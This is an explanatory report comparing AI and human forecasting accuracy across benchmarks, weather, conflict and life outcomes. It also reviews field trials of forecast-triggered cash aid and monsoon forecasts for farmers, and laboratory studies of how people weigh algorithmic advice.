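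The summer gap, on questions from May to August, is far too small to distinguish from chance, but that doesn't show the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point deficit for the bots to a 2.37-point lead. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, and the averages were close only because the bots often won by larger margins. In the summer ranking of individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

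AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that they took the top two places in September. No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the previous Cup, the best AI had come third. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, as Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so luck has a large part in who finishes first. The lead was still changing late in the contest: on 20 August, the leaderboard that de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduced had a bot in first place and people in second and third. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

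ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock first identified through forecasting tournaments. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford later reported scores of 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 62.8 for ordinary people. The top two scores are closer to 50, the score for guessing, than to 100. An official who relies on the best AI as much as on the best human forecasters is therefore relying on forecasts that are often wrong.

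### Which AI, and which people

The institute collected its superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its criticism of the baseline is fair.

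The Metaculus tournament avoids this problem because its professionals work as a team and answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. It also found the two about equally accurate. Good Judgment says Metaculus's professionals still win "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

A more awkward objection is that some AI systems may copy market prices. About half of ForecastBench consists of market questions, which come from prediction platforms where people have already put a price or a probability on the event. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, checked whether any forecaster improved on those prices. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none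 beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so the objection applies to people too.

If a good market price exists, a minister can look it up without buying an AI system. AI would add most on questions that no market covers. The better evidence on those comes from ForecastBench's other type of question, which it generates from data series such as share prices and conflict records. In preliminary results, the Forecasting Research Institute found 17 AI submissions ahead of the superforecasters on these questions. It cautions that such questions favour machines, because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

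The top results also belong to specialised systems, and most officials will use something simpler. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Harford puts language models with no special tuning at just over 61, slightly below ordinary people. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, reports that 21 entries on ForecastBench already ranked above the median member of the public in October 2025. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 65 simple bots of its own with one standard prompt, and only one, which used GPT-5.1 and a news search, finished in the top 20. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised ones.

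Rankings can make a simple bot look better than it is. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, where most entrants answered only a few questions, a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 23rd out of 539, in the top 5%. Among the 42 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, it was also 23rd, slightly below the middle.

Combining bots helps only if the bots are good. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A government that buys one system therefore can't assume it will be as accurate as the winning team.

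Vendors' own comparisons need similar care. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a system from the start-up Samaya beat analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. In a typical quarter, about three quarters of large US companies report earnings above the analysts' average, so a program that added a little to every estimate would also win most of the time. That makes a coin toss, which would rarely produce 40 wins, the wrong benchmark for this result.

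### Weather, war and individual lives

AI forecasts have their strongest record in short-range weather. GenCast, the Google DeepMind model in the heatwave example above, was more accurate than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on about 97% of 1,320 measures. Weather suits AI forecasting because the atmosphere obeys fixed physical laws and researchers have decades of detailed records to train models on. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right, so an official can check a model's record for a particular valley before relying on it.

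There is less evidence on political and economic questions. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system only matched the market's accuracy, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. A finance ministry would have learned little from it that it could not have learned from those prices directly.

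A forecasting method for armed conflict can be highly accurate and still be almost useless to someone who wants to prevent a war. Suppose 20 of 150 countries are at war this year, and next year two of those wars end and two begin in other countries. A rule that every country will stay as it is would be right for 146 countries, or 97%, but would miss both new wars. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) use "the hard problem" to mean forecasting outbreaks in countries with no recent violence. Past fighting is the best predictor of more fighting, so models have little evidence to use in the places where early action could do the most good. Mueller and Rauh improved their forecasts somewhat by adding the topics of newspaper reports.

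The ViEWS project, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It also ran a competition on the harder task of forecasting changes in the level of violence, covering Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) found in *United they stand* that a combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry. An aid agency can reasonably use such forecasts to decide where to send more staff or look more closely, but they are much weaker grounds for announcing that a peaceful country is about to collapse.

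Individual lives have been even harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, including thousands of facts about each family from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. These models predicted only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

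Those models predate modern language models, and richer data have since helped with some outcomes. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens and colleagues, 2024) used Danish health and employment registers to predict early death considerably better than earlier methods did. But *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 40 of the families in the American study, concluded that many such outcomes will probably stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. A better algorithm cannot use events that have not happened yet or that nobody recorded. This limit matters for any system that selects individuals for early help, such as Wisconsin's warnings about pupils who might drop out of school.

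### What a good average hides

A system can score well in a forecasting contest and still be badly calibrated on the questions a particular leader cares about, because the score combines several qualities in one number. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions to 12 language models, including GPT-4. The correct answers were split almost evenly between yes and no, but the models gave yes an average probability well above 50%. This bias would produce false alarms when an official asks whether a flood will come, and false reassurance when the official asks whether the flood wall will hold.

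Newer systems are far more accurate, but their contest results don't show that the underlying models no longer have this fault. Metaculus's *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots adjust the model's probabilities and cap extreme ones. Metaculus's standard prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. A minister's adviser who types a question into a chatbot gets neither correction. In spring 2026, the best bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (by 2.51 points) and better on numerical questions (by 3.47 points), though the samples were small.

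In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT past stock returns and asked it to forecast future ones. Shares that have just risen tend to fall back slightly in the short run, but ChatGPT forecast that they would keep rising, much as human investors do. Its forecasts were also too optimistic, exceeding both past and later returns, but its ranges of likely outcomes were better calibrated than those people give in surveys. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved several times. An overall score from Metaculus or ForecastBench can't show whether their successors have the same biases, because it averages financial questions with all the others. If a housing office used a model that was similarly optimistic about whether tenants could pay their rent, it would offer help to too few of them.

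Average scores are least informative about rare events. Suppose a river floods on 10 days in 1,000. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance every day never warns anybody, yet has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A second forecaster gives 50% on 16 days, eight of which bring floods, and 1% on the rest. The second record would be far more useful to the district, but its score is 0.0061, an improvement of less than 0.004.

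AI models can also be less reliable for rare events unlike those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the European Centre's physics-based model with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, AI models from 2022 and 2023. The physics-based model was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether gaps in training data cause such errors. When they removed all strong cyclones from a model's training data, it failed to forecast the strongest kind and predicted weaker storms instead. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could apply what it had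 learned from other basins. An official might therefore have good reason to trust such a model for an ordinary storm, but much less reason to trust it for one that would break the local record.

Conditions may also change faster than past records suggest. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As an example, he cites their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Repeated errors in the same direction are much better evidence of a fault than a single miss, although Alexander says that some experts don't think there is a problem.

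### Choosing what to ask

Unlike forecasters in a contest, a leader must first choose the question and make sure it will have a clear answer by a certain date. The district official might ask how likely the river is to reach the town bridge, and get a well-calibrated answer, when the real danger is that a lower road to the hospital will flood a day earlier. Good Judgment, which takes its own topics from decision makers, complains that ForecastBench's questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are unlike the new and poorly documented risks its clients ask about. Its clients' questions may well be harder for AI, but Good Judgment's only evidence is a small sample of its own work.

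Leaders also need to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander reports that around November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, meaning questions about how likely one event is if another occurs. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Alexander they expected gradual improvement, and that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

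Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose an official asks how likely deaths are if the district evacuates. Districts evacuate when the worst floods are coming, so the correct answer may be higher than the chance of deaths if the district doesn't evacuate, even though evacuating saves lives. The official needs to compare the same flood with and without the evacuation, but nobody can observe both. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Researchers can use the game to test whether a system distinguishes cause from coincidence at all, though a real district is far more complex.

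Harford also worries that leaders who get their forecasts from a machine will skip the work of making them. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think through what might happen, and one of them might have mentioned the hospital road.

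## Field trials of acting on a forecast

Some aid agencies agree in advance what they will do when a forecast reaches a certain level, and economists have measured whether households fare better when help comes early. Other economists have given forecasts directly to farmers and recorded what they planted.

Anticipatory action is help that agencies release before a disaster or at its onset because a forecast has crossed an agreed level. By 2024 it had become central to the work of the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), Food and Agriculture Organization and humanitarian coordination office, according to *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025).

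### From a forecast to a payment

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Importance of Being Early* that before the flood season an agency needs a trigger (a forecast level fixed in advance), a plan that names who will receive what, and money already set aside. In the scheme they studied, the money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, and the plan was to send cash by phone to poor families along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh.

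On 4 July 2020, forecasts gave a more than 50% chance that the river would stay for three days at a level it reaches about once in five years. This met the trigger for starting preparations, and WFP staff began phoning households on existing lists to check their names and mobile-wallet numbers. On 11 July, the five-day forecast met a second trigger, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which committed WFP to paying. WFP sent the first money on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the central gauge.

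In Nepal, preparations begin when a seven-day forecast gives a 70% chance of a flow that the river reaches about once every two years. Payment requires an alert from the national hydrology and meteorology department, plus either the same 70% chance on a three-day forecast or a measured river height above a level the government has set.

Under this arrangement, leaders make their choice before the crisis. Officials and donors meet while the river is low and agree how likely a flood must be before they spend money on it. When the forecast reaches that probability, staff carry out the decision already made. That should also weaken the motive for waiting that the OECD described, because an official who pays under an agreed rule and then sees no flood can point to the rule.

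Under the cost-loss rule, a 70% threshold suits an action that costs 70% of the loss it prevents. Cash aid seems to justify a lower threshold, because the money still does a poor family some good if no flood comes. The case for a high threshold is that a fund can spend its money only once, so a false alarm in June may leave nothing for a real flood in August.

A fixed trigger also means deciding in advance how far to trust the forecast, so nobody can ignore it on the day out of nervousness. But a badly chosen trigger will lead every office to make the same mistake. Nepal's rule offers some protection, because a forecast doesn't trigger the release of money without the national alert.

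These triggers rely largely on forecasts from national agencies and the Global Flood Awareness System, which the European Commission's emergency service runs. These are hydrological forecasts, which calculate river flow from rainfall and terrain, whereas machine-learning flood models learn the relationship between weather and river flow from past records. The trials in Nepal and Bangladesh therefore test whether early action works and provide only indirect evidence about whether AI forecasts work.

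### The same cash, sooner or later

Families paid early might eat better sooner but end up no better off than families paid later. To test this, Christian and colleagues ran a randomised trial with WFP in 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024. All households received a flood warning, and within each country they received the same sum, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh, so only the payment date differed.

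In Nepal, money began to reach the early group two days after the flood peak and the late group about six weeks after it. In Bangladesh, WFP paid 100 villages about two days before the peak, another 100 about a month after it, and the last 100 about two months after.

Interviewers first visited after the early payments but before anyone else had received money. The early group's food consumption score, which measures how often a household eats each of nine food groups and weights nutritious ones more heavily, was 2.4% higher (p = 0.06, slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance). Early households ate meat on about one more day a month. An index of how often families resorted to measures such as cutting back on food was 6.8% lower. Symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.10 standard deviations lower, and life satisfaction was 0.18 higher. In Bangladesh, the only country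 with data on debt at that stage, early households had borrowed $9 less.

Most of the gain in the food score came from Nepal, where the score rose by 6%. In Bangladesh, where the payment was less than half as large, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance, although another measure of food insecurity improved.

These results don't show that early cash works better than late cash, because the late group had received no cash by the first survey. The second survey is a better test because the late group had also been paid by then. It had received its money more recently than the early group, but was only doing as well. The early group had been better off for some weeks and was no worse off afterwards. By the last survey, eight months after the peak in Nepal and about three months after it in Bangladesh, there was almost no difference between the groups, except that the early group in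 Bangladesh still scored 4% lower on the index of cutting back.

The second survey in Nepal came about six weeks after the late payments, so it could have missed a brief improvement. In Bangladesh, interviewers returned only about two weeks after the second group was paid, and that group still wasn't ahead of the early group. At that visit, the early group's food score was 2.2 points higher than that of villages still waiting for money, so the early cash was still helping about six weeks after it arrived. The second group's score was 1.1 points higher than that of the waiting villages, a difference that could be due to chance.

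The Nepalese half of the trial is a good test of fast relief, but it is less clear how far it supports acting on a forecast. The trigger and the flood's peak were one day apart, and the money came after both, so families couldn't use it to move their goats before the peak. An agency can provide fast relief without a forecast if it can see the water rising and has the money ready.

The trial also doesn't measure the main risk of acting on forecasts, which is paying the wrong people. WFP chose the recipients in every group before the flood, and a severe flood followed both triggers. Normally an agency that waits can see which villages are under water, while one that acts early has to guess. Suppose a payment made to a flooded family after the flood is worth one unit. If only 70% of early payments go to families who are then flooded and the others do no good, an early payment to a flooded family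 must be worth at least 1.43 units (1/0.7) for the early scheme to break even. If cash is worth half a unit to a family that stays dry, because the family is poor anyway, the figure falls to 1.21. Christian and colleagues held targeting equal to measure the gain from speed, so their results can't show whether early payments would break even when forecasts are sometimes wrong.

### Money before the water

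The 2020 payments in Bangladesh arrived in time for families to prepare. WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks' food. It sent the money on average a week before the flood peaked in each household's village. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

WFP had contracted a single mobile-money company, bKash, to make the payments quickly, so it paid only households with working bKash accounts. It left out others on the same lists whose accounts were dormant, blocked or wrongly recorded. Pople and colleagues compared these two groups, which were not randomly assigned, by phoning 9,038 households ten to twelve weeks later.

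Of the households that WFP did not pay, 53% had done something to prepare for the flood, and the share was about six percentage points higher among those it paid. Paid households were also more likely to evacuate livestock (21% against 17%) and less likely to lose goats, sheep or pigs (28% against 31%). Their children were more likely to have eaten three meals the day before (84% against 80%), and their average life satisfaction was 2.4 on a ten-point scale, against 2.0 for unpaid households. In a smaller survey five months after the flood, 29% of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during it, and the payment reduced that share by about 18 percentage points. Some households may have misremembered, although people are unlikely to forget a whole day without food.

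Households with a working account may be better organised than those without, and might have moved their goats even without the payment. The paid group did have slightly more schooling, and Pople and colleagues had no data on income or wealth before the flood. When they looked only at respondents with no schooling, the gains in welfare remained, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically clear. This restriction halved the sample, which would partly explain the weaker results. The evidence is still weakest on preparation, which matters most to the claim that forecasts let people act before the harm.

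Even if the comparison is fair, it is only between early cash and no cash, so it can't show that early cash works better than the same amount paid later. It also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of a warning. WFP didn't tell families that a flood was coming when it phoned to check their accounts, but only 60% of the households that received no cash reported any early warning, and a sudden payment may have acted as a warning.

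The forecast was very accurate at the gauge, where it put the river's peak on 17 July. But satellite images showed that the flood most often peaked in the surveyed villages on 22 July, and in some places not until August. A family that prepared for the date at the gauge would usually have been early, which is safer than being late.

### Investment without a gain in food security

The International Rescue Committee paid much larger sums in a randomised trial in north-east Nigeria. In 2022 its *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* pilot gave $400 to each of 1,450 households in six flood-prone communities of Adamawa state. Half the households received the money in late July, when a flood-risk platform signalled danger, and half on 7 November, after the flood. All the households received warnings.

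Families who received the money early took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and leaving home. They also invested more in livestock and farm equipment, and more of them migrated for work. Yet when interviewers returned in December, the two groups did not differ in food security, other household spending or well-being. The International Rescue Committee suggests that $400 was enough for early recipients to invest and still have money left for food.

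The survey's timing is another possible explanation. The early group had received its money more than four months before the December survey, and the late group only about a month before. Because the survey asked about food in December, it would not have recorded hunger in September, and the trial may have missed the period when early cash helped most. The two groups also lived in the same six communities. If families waiting for money borrowed from neighbours who already had it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

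The results on hardship are mixed too. Early recipients were less likely to skip meals, borrow for food or sell animals. But on a summary measure, a smaller share of them counted as food secure (59%, compared with 64% of the late group). Both groups were far better off than in the spring, when only a little over a third had acceptable diets. Everybody received $400 and December follows the harvest, so the trial can't show how much of that improvement came from the cash.

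Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the pilot. The International Rescue Committee built the platform with Nigerian water and weather agencies, and combined river levels, rainfall, satellite data and local knowledge to set the trigger. The trial compared payment dates, not forecasting methods, so it did not test Google's AI flood forecasts.

| Study | When early cash arrived | What the comparison group received | Randomised? |
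|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, Nepal 2022 | From two days after the peak | The same cash, about six weeks after the peak | Yes |
| Christian and colleagues, Bangladesh 2024 | About two days before the peak | The same cash, one or two months after the peak | Yes |
| Pople and colleagues, Bangladesh 2020 | About a week before the local peak | No cash from the scheme | No |
| International Rescue Committee, Nigeria 2022 | Late July, before peak flooding | The same cash, in November | Yes |

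Machine learning could still improve schemes like these. Pople and colleagues attribute the accuracy of Bangladesh's forecasts to decades of investment in hydrology and to favourable geography, and many flood-prone countries have neither. A model that gave reliable warnings on rivers with few gauges would let agencies use triggers in more places. In Nepal, a few more days' notice could have let people receive the cash before the flood peaked. These are reasons to run the trial, but its result is still unknown.

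### Good news and bad news in Telangana

The cash studies tested the effect of money released on the basis of a forecast. A trial in the southern Indian state of Telangana tested the effect of a forecast on its own. Farmers there must decide how much land to plant, and which crops to grow, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late monsoon shortens the growing season and lowers yields, more for cotton than for rice. In 2022, Burlig, Jina and colleagues offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of the arrival date about 40 days ahead (*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, 2025). Another 100 villages received no offer, and 50 were offered insurance against a late monsoon.

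The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which uses a statistical method, not an AI weather model, to search the preceding months' climate data for signs of an approaching shift. The farmers heard that the method's forecasts had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, and in all of the last ten. ICRISAT, a crop-research institute that farmers in the area already trusted, helped deliver the forecast.

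Interviewers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to place ten beans across periods of about two weeks, with more beans on the more likely periods. After the forecast, expectations in the villages that received it were 26% closer to the true date than in the villages that did not. Because the forecast was right, this also means that the farmers moved about a quarter of the way from what they would otherwise have expected to the forecast.

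The arrival date in Telangana has a standard deviation of about 20 days, so a farmer who knows only the usual date will typically be off by about that much. Suppose the forecast is typically off by 10 days, which is pessimistic given its record. If the two errors are unrelated, the formula for combining forecasts gives the forecast a weight of 400/(100 + 400), or 80%. By that rough standard, a quarter is too low, so the farmers trusted the forecast too little.

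The farmers had some reason to doubt the forecast. It was new to them, and its long record came largely from applying the method to past years, which tends to overstate a method's accuracy. The average also includes the farmers, fewer than 15%, who did not take up the offer. Still, these farmers under-trusted a forecast when their livelihoods were at stake.

The forecast was for an ordinary monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late one. They planted more land, spent more and grew more cash crops, and an index of their farm investment rose by 0.31 standard deviations compared with similar farmers who had no forecast. Farmers who had expected an early monsoon got bad news and planted less land. Their overall investment fell by 0.08 standard deviations, but this could be due to chance. Farmers who had expected an average year changed nothing.

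Burlig and colleagues would have missed much of this if they had looked only at the average farmer, because one group's expansion partly offset another's cutbacks. Any study of whether forecasts change what leaders do has the same problem. A forecast that confirms what an official already believes should have no visible effect, however much the official trusts it, and a reassuring forecast that arrives in time should make the official spend less.

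Households in the forecast villages consumed 7% more food per person, and a broad index of welfare rose slightly. Farmers who got good news from the forecast harvested more, but their profits did not rise, probably in part because heavy floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, harvests and profits followed the changes in investment much more closely. The forecast correctly predicted when the rain would start, but it did not cover how much would fall a month later.

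The trial covers one season, in which the forecast was correct. If the monsoon had come three weeks late, the farmers who planted extra cotton because the forecast gave them good news would have lost the most, and nobody knows whether they would have followed a forecast the next year.

### A forecast for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The weekly text messages gave the chances that continuous rain would begin in each farmer's area over the coming weeks.

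The ministry chose its models with a team led from Chicago that included researchers from Mumbai, Bangalore and Berkeley (University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*). *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how the team tested six AI weather models on predicting when continuous rain starts locally, the date that matters for sowing. India's best-known monsoon forecast gives the arrival date in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, which is a poor guide to the rest of the country. The team chose Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks, and the European Centre's AIFS, which learns entirely from data.

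Neither model was good enough to send out alone. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a forecast should beat what a farmer already knows, including whether it has rained. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June, because in most years it has begun by then. A farmer who can see that it hasn't should put the chance at 42%. A model can therefore seem accurate compared with the 9% estimate without giving the farmer any new information.

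The AI models failed this stricter test for forecasts more than a week ahead, and NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident. The team therefore blended the two models with a statistical model of what farmers would expect, built from 124 years of rain-gauge records. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the farmer-expectation model. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted out to four weeks.

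The strict test also guarded against over-trust. Some farmers will weigh a forecast against their own knowledge, but others will simply believe it, and they gain only if it is better than what they would have thought without it. Aitken and colleagues built the farmers' own information into the forecast and checked its calibration, so that even a farmer who deferred to it completely could expect to benefit. This approach changes the forecast, while most remedies for over-trust try to change the person who reads it. It could also work for a minister's briefing, if the modellers know what the minister already knows.

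The same reasoning explains why the messages gave probabilities. Early rain sometimes stops, and seed sown too soon dies in the dry spell that follows. A 30% chance of such a false start may be too much for a family that lives entirely off its crop, but acceptable to one with a wage coming in. Under the cost-loss rule, the two families have different thresholds, so a message that only said "don't plant yet" would be wrong for one of them. Each family can use the probability to decide for itself, but couldn't work it out from a yes-or-no message. Probabilities help only people who understand them, so the team first tested wordings on groups of farmers.

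In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, but by 29 May it had stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The blended forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score for the season was about 20% better than that of the historical average.

Delivery went less well. The messages covered 28 areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven of them the rain had already begun, by the farming definition, before any message went out, and in five more a message arrived one to three days after it began. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the national weather service declared the monsoon's arrival, which the service defines differently. Aitken and colleagues left the late messages out of their accuracy scores. That is a fair way to assess the model, but the farmers who received those messages got forecasts of rain that had already begun.

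There is little evidence of what the farmers did. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that the minister told parliament about phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. In those surveys, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared land and sowed. Many would have delayed sowing anyway when they saw that the rain had stalled, and some may have given the answer they thought the government callers wanted. Without a comparison group of similar farmers who received no messages, the surveys can't show how many changed their plans because of the forecast.

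Aitken and colleagues think trials should measure changed decisions rather than one season's harvest. A cautious farmer may respond to a worrying forecast by buying drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the year is normal, the farmer earns less but was still right to take the precaution. The argument depends on farmers understanding the forecast correctly, since a misleading message can change decisions too.

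*How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a larger benefit, citing a World Bank finding that AI forecasts let small farmers in the state save up to $560. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show what a typical farmer saved. The trial by Burlig and colleagues doesn't support it either, because the trial used a statistical forecast and its estimate of extra savings was imprecise.

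### Who made the decision

In the cash trials, the agencies had committed beforehand to act, so no official had to decide whether to act after reading a forecast. Researchers chose at random which households got their money first. The trials support the premises that early action can reduce harm and that it can work better than the same help given later, at least for a few weeks. They don't test the premise that a leader has the authority, money and incentive to act, because a signed agreement had supplied all three. Leaders without such an agreement have sometimes received a good warning and done nothing.

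The farmers in Telangana did choose freely, so their choices are better evidence of how people respond to a forecast. But they risked their own crops and answered mainly to their own households, so they may respond differently from a minister, who spends public money and answers to voters.

The closest thing to evidence about an organisation is WFP's record in Bangladesh. WFP delivered cash 100 days after the flood peak in 2019 and mostly before the peak in 2020, reportedly at half the operating cost. The new trigger and the money set aside for it were probably the main reasons. But WFP also paid through mobile wallets in 2020, and comparing two floods can't separate the causes. To find out whether forecasts make leaders act earlier, researchers would have to give forecasts to officials in some districts but not others, leave all the officials free to spend, and compare when they spent.

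## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh forecasts

The farmers in Telangana moved about a quarter of the way towards a forecast that deserved more weight. Psychologists study the same behaviour in the laboratory, where they can control how good the forecast is, who appears to have made it, and whether people have seen it fail. The best-known experiments found more under-trust than over-trust, but the evidence on chatbots gives more reason to worry about over-trust.

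### Measuring how far advice moves people

In the standard experiment, a participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and then gives a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice from these three numbers:

weight of advice = (final − first)/(advice − first).

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of a possible 40, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure also works for probabilities. An official who puts the chance of a flood at 20%, reads a forecast of 60% and ends at 30% has given the forecast a weight of 0.25.

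Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people usually move 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice. Moving 50% of the way would be best if the adviser is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors, so people normally give advice too little weight. Psychologists attribute this mostly to people overrating their own judgement.

The measure can be hard to interpret. If the first estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final estimate 110, the weight is 5, which makes little sense, so researchers often limit the result to between 0 and 1. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the participants ignored it and half adopted it completely. Judging whether a weight is too high or too low requires comparing it with the best weight, which comes from the formula for combining forecasts.

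### Before and after the first mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school and forecast how well real students had done there. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw their own results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

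The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were far less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat them. Confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Seeing their own larger errors did not reduce participants' confidence in themselves by a statistically significant amount.

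It was reasonable for anyone who expected a near-perfect model to lose some confidence in it after learning that it missed by about 23 percentiles on average. But the alternative missed by about 27, and participants did not hold it to the same standard.

Seeing a model perform seems to put people off it less when it outperforms them by a wider margin. In two further studies, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it, but the effect was smaller. In the larger of the two studies, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

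Logg and colleagues then found what looked like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other participants. Algorithms also had more influence when people forecast the popularity of songs and who would find whom attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the attraction result, expected people to prefer human advice.

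Both findings can be true because one describes people before they see an algorithm make mistakes and the other describes them afterward. Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst's comparison group, who either preferred the model or were indifferent before seeing any results. The two experiments also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. An official deciding whether to believe a flood model is usually weighing it against their own judgment.

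People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's without trusting the algorithm too much. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 participants received either the guess of one randomly chosen person or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. The best weight is about 0.5 for the single guess and close to 1 for the algorithm's estimate. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they preferred the algorithm but under-trusted it by a wider margin.

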